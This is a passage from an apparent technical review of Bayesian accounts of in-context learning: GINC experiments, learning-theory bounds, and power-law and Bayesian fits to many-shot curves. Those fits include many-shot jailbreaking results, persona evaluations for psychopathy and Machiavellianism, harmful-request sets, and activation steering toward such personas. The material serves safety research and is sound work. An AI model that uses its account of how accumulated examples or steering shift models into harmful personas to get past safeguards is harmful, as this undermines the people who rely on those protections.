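With the 50-token vocabulary, the two larger transformers, with 12 and 16 layers, had the same loss on new documents (1.33), but the 16-layer one was more accurate on prompts. Xie and colleagues suggest that size may improve in-context learning even when it doesn't improve the loss. The evidence for this is thin, since the margins of error overlap (±7.1 points for 12 layers and ±3.4 for 16) and the advantage disappears with the largest vocabulary. The LSTM is a better example of how two networks can predict ordinary documents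 about equally well and still respond quite differently to prompts. Its loss was slightly worse, at 1.35, yet it was 11 points more accurate than the 16-layer transformer.

In-context learning failed when the researchers removed the structure the theory depends on. A transformer trained on documents from a single hypothesis did no better with more examples in its prompt. Neither did one trained on random transitions, although it had seen every possible pair of neighboring tokens. A normally trained transformer also failed on prompts from five hypotheses that were not used in its training. We would expect this if the network was identifying one of the hypotheses it already had.

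Other results fit the Bayesian account less well. The researchers tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same examples. In the simplest Bayesian model, each example adds its evidence to a running sum, so the order can't matter. It can matter somewhat in a hidden Markov model, because rearranging the examples changes the transitions between them, but the theorem covers only infinitely long prompts and doesn't predict how large the effect should be with four examples.

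In a version of GINC with 12 hypotheses and more predictable transitions, the network was less accurate with the first few examples than with none, though it could recover as more were added. GPT-3 showed a similar dip on some benchmarks. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar structure distracts the model at first. The dip makes it harder to infer a prior from the start of an in-context learning curve, because under the simple formula, the demonstrated answer becomes steadily more probable.

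The researchers also tested how the length of the examples in the prompt affects GPT-3, using LAMBADA, a passage-completion test. Accuracy was 69.8% with five short examples and 70.7% with five examples about twice as long. Repeating the five short examples gave 69.6%, while using ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The differences are small, but they suggest that longer prompts help when they contain new evidence.

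Since all five hypotheses in the main version of GINC have the same prior, these experiments can't show how the number of shots depends on the prior. Arora and colleagues later used GINC to compare formulas for in-context learning curves.

### Finite prompts and imperfect networks

A theorem about infinitely many examples is of limited use for studying the effect of a particular number of them. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proves a result for finite prompts. The result applies to mixtures of many kinds, not only hidden Markov models, and allows for a network that has learned the pretraining distribution imperfectly. It uses the "probably approximately correct" framework from learning theory, which is a way to work out how many examples are needed to bring the error within a chosen margin of the best possible, with a chosen probability.

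They assume that passages on either side of a delimiter are nearly independent under each hypothesis, that every token has at least some minimum positive probability, and that every hypothesis has at least some minimum positive prior. The number of shots needed then grows at most as a polynomial in several quantities, including one over the KL divergence between the hypotheses and the logarithm of one over the smallest prior. This bound resembles the crossover formula but is looser, because a polynomial could rise much faster than a straight line.

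The guarantee also requires a lot of evidence per shot. Its lemma requires a KL divergence of more than 8 ln(1/c), where c is at most the smallest probability of any token. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, some token must have a probability of 1/50,000 or less, so each shot must provide more than 86 nats of evidence. In the worked example with a crossover at 17 shots, each shot provided 0.405. Prompts of short questions with one-word answers could easily fail to meet the theorem's condition and still work in practice.

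Wies and colleagues prove that their result holds even if the answers in the shots are randomly flipped, which fits the earlier experiment with random answers. They conclude that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning it. Zhang and colleagues find something similar for wrong answers, though their bound on the error falls exponentially with the square root of the number of shots.

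For correct shots, Zhang and colleagues connect the error directly to the prior. They describe in-context learning as Bayesian model averaging, another name for forecasting with the posterior predictive. They show that after n shots, the average excess loss per shot of a perfectly trained model is at most

ln(1/ρ)/n

This is the surprise budget divided by the number of shots. For an imperfectly trained network, there is also a term for the pretraining error, which does not shrink as the prompt gets longer. The total excess loss may therefore keep rising with every shot instead of leveling off at ln(1/ρ).

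Zhang and colleagues also ask whether a transformer's attention mechanism could do the averaging. They construct a variant of attention that does so exactly for a linear problem with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, and show that ordinary attention gives the same result, up to a constant factor, when the prompt is infinitely long. A transformer could therefore do something close to this calculation, but this doesn't show that training leads it to do so.

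### Tasks assembled from parts

A fixed list of hypotheses can't explain how models perform tasks that no training document contains. In one such task, described in the Stanford AI Lab post, GPT-3 learned from examples to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) replaces the list with a grammar. In this theory, documents are built from reusable operations, such as naming a country's capital or repeating a pattern for several objects, and a new task can be a new combination of them.

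A task's description length is the number of steps needed to build it in the grammar. Hahn and Goyal bound the total number of errors an ideal predictor makes as a prompt grows one example at a time. Averaged over the choice of inputs, this total is at most a constant times the sum of the task's description length and a measure of how hard it is to repeat an operation in the grammar. If repetition is easy, the total hardly grows with the number of examples, so the error rate must fall toward zero.

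This is related to the surprise budget. In the paper's grammar, a structure with description length D has a prior probability ρ of at least e^(−cD) for some constant c, so ln(1/ρ) is at most cD. A longer description allows a lower prior and a larger total error. A task's prior then depends on how common its parts are and how many it needs, even if the whole task never appeared in training.

Hahn and Goyal tested this with transformers of up to 85 million weights, trained on 500 million tokens from a small artificial grammar. The largest were nearly perfect at inferring a function from the examples in the prompt and applying it, and more complicated tasks tended to need longer prompts. The same held for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, on artificial tasks such as reversing and shifting strings of letters. Networks trained on data modeled on GINC failed Hahn and Goyal's tests. This doesn't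 contradict the results of Xie and colleagues, whose prompts came from the same five hypotheses as their training documents.

The researchers also kept two functions from appearing in the same training document, then tested the networks on tasks that involved both. Accuracy barely dropped on most tasks. But when a task required applying one function to the result of the other in a single step, even the largest network failed unless the examples included the intermediate result. Models can therefore identify some new combinations of familiar parts from examples, but a small real network can identify fewer than the mathematics of an ideal predictor implies.

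### Which prior does a network learn?

The same training data can be compatible with more than one prior. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* compares networks trained on a limited set of tasks with two ideal Bayesian predictors: a memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only the training tasks, and a generalizing predictor, whose prior covers the wider distribution those tasks came from.

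Suppose the training data come from eight coins, each with a chance of heads picked at random between 0 and 1. After many tosses of a ninth coin, the memorizing predictor would settle on whichever of the eight was most similar, because it gives every other value a prior of zero. The generalizing predictor would approach the ninth coin's actual chance of heads. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Raventós and colleagues that found both kinds of behavior. Networks trained on a small set of linear functions acted like the ideal Bayesian predictor for that set, while networks trained on a larger set acted like least squares, a standard method that can fit any linear function. The prior that best describes a network may therefore depend on how varied its training was, as well as on how often each task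 occurred.

Some researchers describe in-context learning without mentioning priors. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveys the Bayesian theories alongside accounts based on regression, gradient descent (the method that adjusts weights in training) and the network's internal circuits. These accounts are sometimes equivalent. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that under squared-error loss, with fixed features and a linear output, two ways of adapting to context are both equivalent to kernel ridge regression, which fits a curve to data while penalizing large coefficients. If the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, the penalty corresponds to the prior, and the fitted curve is the mean of the Bayesian forecast. In such cases, we can't tell from a network's outputs whether it is doing regression or Bayesian inference. The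 proof covers only numerical prediction under these strict conditions, so the equivalence may not hold for ordinary text.

### Where the prior comes from

In these theories, ρ comes from the training text. In GINC, it is one fifth because, on average, one document in five follows each hypothesis. In Hahn and Goyal's theory, it also depends on how common a task's component operations are. None of the theories gives the model a goal or a preference. If one training document in a million had a threatening narrator, a model that fitted the text perfectly would start a new document with a one-in-a-million prior for such a narrator. The prior would be the same whether or not the model itself had any tendency to threaten people.

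Some evidence from real models suggests that frequency in the training text matters, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. The Stanford AI Lab post describes a study by Razeghi and colleagues of GPT-J, an open model whose training text is public. The model did better on arithmetic problems when the numbers in them had occurred more often in that text. The post suggests that familiar terms give the model better evidence about which task to do, which would mean a larger Δ in the crossover formula, not a larger ρ. Mao and colleagues note that work on the Bayesian framework has relied on synthetic data or pure theory.

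The theories also describe only pretraining. Reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to match the frequencies of a body of text, so the optimal-predictor argument doesn't apply to it directly. A formula may still give a value for ρ after reinforcement learning, but that value need not match how often anything occurred in the training text.

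## Which formulas fit the measured effect of adding examples?

An estimate of ρ is reliable only if the Bayesian formula behind it fits the in-context learning curves of real models. The formula is more convincing if it fits them better than formulas without a prior, the best known of which is a power law.

### The power law

Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), measured how the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated answer falls as a prompt gets longer. Their formula is

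negative log-likelihood = C × n^(−α) + F

C sets the height of the curve and α sets how quickly it falls. F, which the paper writes as K, is the level the curve approaches as the number of shots grows. If C is 2, α is 0.5 and F is zero, every fourfold increase in shots halves the negative log-likelihood, so the probability of the answer rises from 14% with one shot to 37% with 4, 61% with 16 and 78% with 64. When F is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes.

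The researchers used log probabilities to detect changes in the likelihood of answers still too rare to appear in samples. They tested the base model behind Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and found power laws on six harmless question sets covering trivia, common sense, logic and popular misconceptions.

They found them on persona evaluations too, which are sets of yes/no questions that test whether a model answers as someone with a given trait would. Each question asks whether the model would say a given statement, for instance that ethics are arbitrary. Ethan Perez and colleagues published the collection in 2022, and most later work on in-context learning curves for undesirable traits draws on it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* uses sets in which "Yes" fits the trait in half the questions and "No" in the other half, so a model can't match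 the persona just by agreeing with everything. The answer is a single word whose probability the experimenter can read directly, and models often go from rarely matching a persona to nearly always matching it within 128 shots, so the whole curve is visible. But the answers are only what a model says about itself, and it may act differently when given a task.

On the psychopathy questions, five models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) followed a power law once the prompt had enough shots. With few shots the fit is less good, and with none the formula fails completely, because n^(−α) becomes infinite and the answer would have a probability of zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also tried a bounded power law:

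negative log-likelihood = C × (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + F

This curve is nearly flat while n is well below n_c and becomes a power law above it. It described the psychopathy results accurately even for small n, though the researchers acknowledge that the extra parameter might explain the improvement. They also tried a six-parameter formula that adds a term for model size. For models of up to 52 billion weights, it fitted the results on TruthfulQA (questions about misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), but not those on the psychopathy questions.

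### Where a power law could come from

None of these formulas contains a hypothesis or a prior, and Anil and colleagues offer a derivation that doesn't need them either, based on a simplified transformer. In it, one attention head averages a vector from each shot, and the rest of the network turns that average and the final question into an answer. With randomly chosen shots, the average differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The effects of deviations in opposite directions cancel to a first approximation, leaving an effect that depends on the square of the deviation. The gap between the expected probability of the answer and its limit therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with α = 1.

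The derivation gives the same exponent for every network, but the measured exponents differed. Among models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, larger models generally had larger exponents. Arora and colleagues also report that formulas that level off at both ends fit real models better than the plain power law does. They conclude that the simplified transformer must be missing the real mechanism.

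A Bayesian predictor can also produce a power law. If a speaker's rate of bold answers can be any number between 0 and 1, the predictor's total excess loss after n shots is about half the logarithm of n, as in Hutter's bound. The excess loss on each new shot is then about 1/(2n), again a power law with an exponent of 1.

Smaller exponents are harder to reconcile with a fixed prior. Under the surprise budget, a Bayesian mixture's total excess loss can't exceed ln(1/ρ). In the example with C = 2 and α = 0.5, the losses above the floor add up to 37 units over the first 100 shots and 397 over the first 10,000. If the floor is the loss of a predictor that knew the right hypothesis, the prior on that hypothesis would have to be less than 1 in 10¹⁶ to fit the first 100 shots, and even smaller to fit a longer prompt. No positive prior would allow this power law to continue forever, though real prompts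 are finite.

A power law can also come from differences in how common the things to be learned are. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) considers a learner mastering many separate situations. If there are 100 of them, all equally common, the share still unmastered after n examples is about e^(−n/100), which is 37% after 100 examples and under 1% after 500. If a few situations are common and a long tail of others are rare, the same learning process gives a power law, so the shape of the curve doesn't identify the process that produced it.

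### Deriving the Bayesian law

Arora and colleagues derive their formula from Bayes' rule. Suppose there are M hypotheses. Hypothesis m has prior ρ_m and gives the shot x a probability p_m(x). If the shots are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, the probability of a whole prompt under hypothesis m is the product of the probabilities of its shots. Bayes' rule then gives

P(m | x₁…xₙ) = ρ_m p_m(x₁)…p_m(xₙ) / Σ ρ_j p_j(x₁)…p_j(xₙ), summed over the hypotheses j

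The posterior predictive for the next shot x is

P(x | x₁…xₙ) = Σ ρ_m p_m(x) p_m(x₁)…p_m(xₙ) / Σ ρ_m p_m(x₁)…p_m(xₙ), with both sums over m

This applies to one particular prompt. An in-context learning curve is an average over many prompts, and the average of a ratio like this has no simple form. Arora and colleagues remove the difficulty by assuming that all the shots are identical, including the one to be predicted. Each product of n probabilities then becomes an nth power:

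P(n) = Σ ρ_m p_m^(n+1) / Σ ρ_m p_m^n

We can check the formula against the coin puzzle. After two heads, the formula gives a 48% chance that the next toss is heads, which matches the table.

Real shots are not identical, which affects how to interpret the formula's numbers. Suppose the hypothesis gives every demonstrated answer a probability of 0.9, while its rival gives 0.9 to half of them and 0.3 to the rest. The rival's average is 0.6, as in the worked example with the crossover at 17 shots. But half the shots provide no evidence and the other half provide ln 3 each, for an average of 0.55 per shot instead of 0.41. The crossover therefore comes after about 13 shots, while a formula that uses only the average probabilities would put it at 17.

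The efficiency coefficient K, which multiplies n in both exponents, can compensate for such differences. In this example, a K of about 1.35 would give the right crossover. With two hypotheses, the result is the formula given earlier.

The formula still has too many adjustable numbers. To describe M kinds of examples, it needs the probability of each kind under each of M hypotheses, plus M priors. With five hypotheses that makes 30, and K brings the total to 31. Twenty of these are the probabilities of examples under hypotheses other than their own, which the curves don't directly show. Arora and colleagues reduce the number by tying parameters, or forcing some of them to be equal. Each hypothesis then has one probability for its own kind of example and another that is the same for every other kind. This leaves 16 adjustable numbers for five hypotheses, compared with 15 for the power law.

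### A test with known priors

The researchers compared this law with the power law, the bounded power law and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n, which resembles the bounded law closely:

negative log-likelihood = C / (1 + (n/n_c)^α) + F

The researchers trained small networks on GINC, the synthetic dataset with five equally probable hypotheses, using about the same amount of computation for each network. Networks with one or two layers didn't learn from examples in the prompt, so the averages cover those with 3, 4, 8, 12 and 16 layers. For each shot, they recorded the probability that the network assigned to the correct last token.

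They measured error as the root-mean-square difference between predicted and measured probabilities, divided by the average measured probability. An error of 0.027 means the typical miss is 2.7% of that average. They fitted each law to whole curves, and then to only the first 5% of each curve to see how well it predicted the rest.

| Law | Adjustable numbers for five hypotheses | Error on whole curves | Error predicting from the first 5% |
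|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15 | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power | 20 | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic | 20 | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian, tied | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Bayesian, untied | 31 | 0.0269 | 0.1820 |

The laws fit whole curves almost equally well, but the tied Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with the lowest error at all five network depths. It also came first when the researchers trained every network for the same number of passes through the data instead of with the same amount of computation. The untied version predicted worst. With so little data, many combinations of its 31 adjustable numbers match the beginning of a curve and then diverge. Both versions use Bayes' rule, so the tied law's success must depend partly on its restrictions.

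The Bayesian law had an advantage only when predicting from very few examples. The networks could read 1,024 tokens at once, enough for about 93 ten-token shots with their delimiters, so a fit to 5% of the curve would have used at most five shots. Given 10% of each curve, the power law had a slightly lower average error than the Bayesian law (0.042 against 0.044) and beat it in the three deepest networks. Given half the curve, all four laws had errors of about 0.029.

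The true priors were uniform, and the fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform too, more so with longer shots. K generally rose with the length of the shots, as it should if longer shots carry more evidence. These results make the parameters more credible, but only for an easy case. With five equal priors, the odds against any one hypothesis are just 4 to 1, so recovering them is only weak evidence that a fit could recover a prior of 1 in 1,000,000. Unequal priors would have been a stricter test, because a fit that barely depended on the priors could also return values close to uniform.

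All four laws also fitted less well after further training, with errors of about 0.07 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.08 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

### Seven Gemma and Llama models

Arora and colleagues then fitted the laws to seven instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They used six question sets: CREAK, which tests whether models can tell true statements from false ones; LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning; persona evaluations for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy; and a set of harmful requests. For each model and set, they ran 50 prompts that filled the available context, up to about 8,000 tokens. They discarded the last 10% because many models deteriorated there.

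The ranking of the laws depends heavily on the set of harmful requests. The right-hand column below shows the average published error for the other five sets.

| Law | Mean error, all six sets | Mean error without harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.1599 | 0.0675 |
| Bayesian | 0.1628 | 0.0709 |
| Bounded power | 0.1637 | 0.0675 |
| Power | 0.1675 | 0.0699 |

Most of the differences in overall mean error are not statistically significant, but the logistic curve's error is significantly lower than the Bayesian law's. The Bayesian law's mean error is slightly lower than the bounded power law's because of a single case, Gemma 7B on harmful requests, where their errors were 0.42 and 0.58 respectively. Without the harmful requests, the Bayesian law has the highest mean error of the four. Errors on that set are large for every law, reaching 1.2 for Gemma 2B. This may be partly because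 the error measure divides by the average probability, which makes errors look large when the demonstrated answer remains improbable.

These fits used whole curves. The evidence that the Bayesian law predicts better from a few shots comes from GINC, and it is uncertain whether the advantage carries over to models trained on ordinary text.

Arora and colleagues regard the results as compatible with a Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning, but they don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well. They see the main advantage of their law as its interpretable parameters. A logistic curve may fit slightly better, but it has no parameter that represents a prior.

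### Refits on newer models

The March 2026 version of *Belief Dynamics* reports the main later refit, which covers four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Its formula adds evidence to a starting constant, gives later examples less weight, and includes a term for activation steering. The researchers measured the models' answers with 0 to 128 examples at a range of steering strengths, using 100 random sequences of examples in each condition.

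Predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.97 or 0.98 in all four models. Predicted and measured crossover counts had a correlation of 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The formula also worked for traits and tasks other than the undesirable personas. The correlation was 0.96 on a task with three possible answers, where the model had to learn scrambled labels for the mood of financial news. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the models readily express without examples, such as an interest in science.

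The researchers tested these predictions on data left out of the fit, which rules out simple memorization of the results. But they left out steering strengths rather than long prompts, so the test shows that the formula can fill in the curve for an untried steering strength. It doesn't show that results from the first few examples predict the effect of adding more. A high correlation is also easier to achieve when steering and examples together move the probability across most of its range, and it would be the same if every prediction were ten percentage points too high.

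The researchers also estimated the prior odds in this refit, fitting them as a free constant along with three other numbers. The experiment provides no independent value to compare that constant with, unlike GINC, where the priors are known.

Some newer results don't fit any of these laws. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) tested models with 4 to 128 randomly chosen examples. Tasks with open-ended answers tended to benefit steadily from more examples. But on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2.5-7B was far ahead of the other models with 4 examples and last with 128, and changing how the examples were selected made no difference. The other three laws, like the Bayesian one, predict that demonstrated answers become more probable or stay level as examples are added. A falling score would need a further explanation,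 such as trouble with long prompts.

### How far to trust a fitted prior

A small error means that the curve is consistent with the fitted prior, but depending on the curve, very different priors may fit it too. On LogiQA, all four laws had the same error for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, 0.1278. We would expect this if the curve were nearly flat, since every law can reproduce a flat line. The Bayesian law can do so with a prior close to one, with examples that carry almost no evidence, or with two hypotheses that give the answer the same probability, and the fit can't distinguish between these explanations. The fitted K for this set was 1.54, compared with 0.03 to 0.22 for the same model on the other five sets, which may reflect this ambiguity more than unusual efficiency at learning logic.

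If the curve stops before it bends toward its ceiling, the data determine less than the full set of parameters. While the hypothesis is still improbable, the answer's probability is approximately

floor + (ceiling − floor) × ρ × e^(nΔ)

The prior and the gap between floor and ceiling appear in this formula only as a product, so doubling the prior and halving the gap gives almost the same early curve. In the worked example, with a floor of 60%, a ceiling of 90% and a prior of 1 in 1,000, the answer has a probability of 61.6% after 10 shots. With the same floor and the same evidence per shot, a ceiling of 75% and a prior of 1 in 500 also give 61.6%. After 20 shots, the probability is 83% in the first case and 73% in the second.

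A fitted prior also depends on which alternatives the formula includes. For the persona evaluations, Arora and colleagues fitted answers with a trait and answers without it together, so the psychopathic persona's prior is its share of the probability split between it and a non-psychopathic persona. If the formula included more personas, the fitted prior for the same persona in the same model could be different.

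Statisticians also express the strength of a prior as a prior effective sample size, the number of observations the prior is worth. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) mentions this measure when comparing task descriptions with examples. A crossover count gives a similar measure for a language model. It is closer than ρ to what the experiment measures, but it applies to only one kind of example.

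Averaging causes a more serious error. *Belief Dynamics* notes that its formula fits averages of a model's behavior better than the raw data. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 1 in 1,000 on every prompt, but half of the prompts contain strong examples and bring it to 50% probability at 10 shots, while the other half contain weak ones and bring it there at 30. The average probability of the hypothesis is then 25% at 10 shots and 54% at 20. Extending a straight line through the corresponding log odds back to zero shots would give prior odds of about 10 to 1 against, instead of 999 to 1. With only two kinds of prompts, the average curve has a visible plateau near 50%, which would reveal the error. If example strength varied continuously, the plateau would disappear, and a smooth formula could fit the average well while greatly overstating the prior.

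## Why do later examples count for less than the simplest theory says?

If a model chooses between two fixed hypotheses, its excess loss should fall exponentially once the correct one is much more probable than the other. In the worked example with a prior of 1 in 1,000, each shot divides the odds of the wrong hypothesis by 1.5. After 30 shots, the model's loss on the next answer is about 0.0017 higher than that of a predictor that used the correct hypothesis from the start. After 40 shots, this excess is only 0.00003, which is 58 times smaller. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, the same ten shots would reduce the excess by just 13%. The curves that Anil and colleagues measured look more like the power law.

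A power law and a Bayesian mixture also differ in their total excess surprise, which can't exceed ln(1/ρ) for a mixture that gives the correct hypothesis a prior of ρ. Suppose the excess on the nth shot is n^(−α). If α is 1, the total passes this limit after about 560 shots for a prior of 1 in 1,000, and after about 560,000 shots for a prior of 1 in 1,000,000. If α is 0.5, it passes those limits after 18 and 58 shots. For any α of 1 or less, the total grows without limit, so a single hypothesis with a fixed nonzero prior can't produce such a power law if it continues forever.

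This argument still applies if the curve is an average over many prompts. Averaging exponential curves with different rates can approximate a power law for a while. But if the hypothesis has the same prior on every prompt, the total for each prompt has the same limit, so the average total can't exceed that limit either.

### Explanations that keep Bayes' rule

Later examples may count for less because they repeat what earlier ones showed. The simplest theory treats examples as independent once the hypothesis is fixed, but a thousand questions about one personality trait will inevitably overlap. Suppose a prompt has 100 examples, ten questions in ten wordings each, and each speaker answers every wording of a question the same way. Then only the first wording of each question provides evidence. At 0.405 units per question, the whole prompt provides 4.05 units instead of 40.5.

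If the shots are drawn at random from 50 such questions, with many wordings of each, 10 shots cover about 9 different questions on average, 50 shots cover about 32, and 128 shots cover about 46, so the evidence builds up quickly at first and then levels off. An ideal Bayesian predictor would show this slowdown too, because a repeated question carries less information.

Redundant examples can delay a crossover, but they can't explain a total excess loss that exceeds the budget, because the inequality behind the budget holds whether or not the examples are independent. With redundant examples, a Bayesian predictor takes longer to use up the same budget.

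With a continuum of hypotheses, the information that examples can provide has no such fixed limit. *Predictability, complexity and learning*, a mathematical study of how much past data reveal about future data, reports simulations of chains of a billion spins, units that point either up or down and influence one another. In one chain, the strength of the influence never changed, and the information useful for prediction stayed constant as the length increased. In another, the strength was reset at regular intervals, so there was one number to learn in each stretch, and the information grew logarithmically with length. In a third, distant spins also influenced each other, so there were many numbers to learn, and the information grew as a power of the length.

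The excess loss on each new example is the rate at which this information grows. If k adjustable numbers describe a speaker, the excess on the nth shot is about k/(2n), which is 0.05 for ten numbers at the 100th shot. Increasing k raises the curve, but the excess still falls as 1/n, so the exponent stays at 1. For an exponent of 0.5, the total information must grow like the square root of n, which can happen if longer prompts keep revealing finer detail about the speaker.

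Ordinary prose may be like this. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* reports power-law growth in Claude Shannon's experiment, where people guessed English text, and in later analyses of large text collections. But there is much more to learn from English prose than from one speaker's yes/no answers, so these results are only weak evidence about persona evaluations.

When a trait can vary continuously, the forecast of the next answer can also improve slowly while evidence about the trait builds up quickly. Suppose a speaker's rate of bold answers could be anything between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. After ten bold answers and no others, the odds that the next will be bold are 11 to 1. The odds that the speaker is bold more than half the time are already 2,047 to 1, and each further bold answer roughly doubles them. An experimenter who mistook the odds of the answer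 for the odds of the trait would think that each further answer provided less evidence about the trait, because the first bold answer adds 0.69 to the log odds that the next will be bold and the tenth adds only 0.10.

### When models make poor use of later examples

A model might also give later examples less weight than Bayes' rule requires. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, tested this in small transformers. They trained the networks to predict points on noisy curves from examples, a problem for which they could calculate the best possible Bayesian prediction. They compared how many examples the networks and the ideal Bayesian predictor needed to reach the same accuracy.

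To reach accuracy levels that took it about 19 examples, the network needed at most 10% more examples than the ideal predictor. To reach the highest levels, it needed about 45% more. Joo and Klabjan attribute the difference to an error in the network itself that doesn't shrink as the prompt gets longer. Early in the prompt, one additional example can make up for this error, but later examples carry less new information, so it takes more of them. Unfamiliar prompt lengths can't fully explain the inefficiency, because it appeared within the 50-example length the networks had trained on. Larger networks and longer training prompts reduced the error but didn't remove the pattern.

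*Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff. A longer context lowers the loss of an ideal predictor but increases the model's own approximation error. Beyond some optimal length, the second effect is larger, so extra text makes the predictions worse.

The penalty that Joo and Klabjan measured is fairly small. Needing 45% more examples would move the crossover in the worked example from 17 shots to about 25. But their task is very different from adopting a persona, so a language model could discount later examples much more heavily.

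### Examples and steering in one formula

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* builds a discount into the Bayesian formula:

log odds = a·m + b + γ·n^(1−d)

Here b is the log prior odds of the hypothesis and n is the number of shots. The discount exponent d says how quickly the value of additional shots declines, and γ sets the overall amount of evidence. If d is zero, every shot adds γ, as in the simplest theory. If d is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of n. The remaining term is for activation steering. (In this formula, a and b are not the answer probabilities from the earlier one.)

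As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering adds another list, the steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer, without changing the prompt or the weights. To make a vector for a persona, the researchers recorded the activations for question-and-answer pairs that matched the persona and for pairs that didn't, averaged each group, and subtracted the second average from the first. They multiplied the vector by a strength m before adding it. A positive m pushes the model toward the persona, and a negative m pushes it away.

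The claim that steering adds a constant to the log odds depends on the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If a weighted sum of the activations gives the log odds of a concept, then moving the activations m steps in the concept's direction changes the log odds by a·m, whatever the prompt contains. *Belief Dynamics* (ICML 2026) interprets this as a change in the prior. The constant could also represent a fixed piece of extra evidence, since the formula would be the same, but calling it a prior makes sense because its effect doesn't depend on what the examples contain.

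The researchers derive the discount from how the model's loss falls as examples are added. They first assume that a hypothesis loses the same amount of log-likelihood for each answer that doesn't fit it. Every example in the prompt fits the persona, so only the alternative loses log-likelihood, at one unit per example. Without a discount, the evidence would therefore be proportional to n, the number of examples. They then assume that the model's loss on the nth example falls as A·n^(−d), as in the measured power laws. They add up this loss over the prompt and divide it by n, the total loss for a learner that loses one unit on every example. This gives a discount factor of approximately γ·n^(−d), with γ = A/(1−d). Multiplying the undiscounted evidence by this factor gives γ·n^(1−d). The method comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, which used it for the strategies that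 networks learn during training.

So d is fitted to the observed slowdown, not derived from Bayes' rule. A good fit can't show whether the slowdown comes from redundant examples, a continuum of hypotheses or poor use of evidence. The formula also doesn't fully reproduce the power law it is based on. *Belief Dynamics* equates the probability of the persona's answer with that of the persona, so the loss in its formula eventually falls in proportion to e^(−γn^(1−d)). This is slower than a plain exponential but faster than any power law. For the loss to keep falling as n^(−α), the log odds would have to grow only as α ln n. The two curves can look similar across the first hundred shots but give very different forecasts for ten thousand.

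### Testing the formula on five personas

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five sets of 1,000 persona questions, on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each prompt included up to 128 of these questions with the persona's answers, written as earlier turns of a conversation.

For each set, they tested 25 shot counts at each of 29 steering strengths, then fitted the formula's four numbers (a, b, γ and d) to the resulting 725 averages. The correlations for this model, 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover counts, come from ten rounds of cross-validation. In each round, they left out two or three neighboring steering strengths and predicted the results at those strengths from the rest.

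Examples and steering combined much as the formula predicts. At a fixed number of shots, the probability of the persona's answer followed an S-shaped curve as steering got stronger, as it would if the log odds changed steadily. Near a crossover, a small change in either the steering strength or the number of shots can therefore cause a large change in behavior.

The additive pattern holds only for moderate steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering worked as predicted for strengths between −3 and 3 on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two sets. Under very strong steering, the probability drifts toward chance. The formula can't produce this drift, because adding ever more to the log odds should bring the probability closer to 100%.

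*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit. Xu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B at the layers used in *Belief Dynamics*, and compared the probabilities of paired answers, one that expressed a concept and one that didn't. The log odds changed in proportion to the steering strength when it was small, then flattened out. The models were best at producing coherent, relevant answers with little or no steering, and got worse as steering got stronger. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong steering moves the activations outside the range that the rest of the network learned to process. Treating steering as a change in the prior therefore seems reasonable only when the steering is weak.

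In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that these models may represent the concept in a nonlinear way or not represent it at all, or that their method failed to find the right vector. They used only one method for making steering vectors. They also couldn't explain why vectors computed from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than those computed from a single question, even after both were scaled to the same length.

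Two other limits matter for estimating priors. The formula compares a persona with everything else, so it can't represent several competing personas. The researchers also fitted it to averages over many prompts, so the fitted d may reflect differences between prompts as well as a real decline in the value of later shots.

### Reading a prior from a discounted curve

Without steering, the crossover formula becomes

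n* = [ln((1−ρ)/ρ) / γ]^(1/(1−d))

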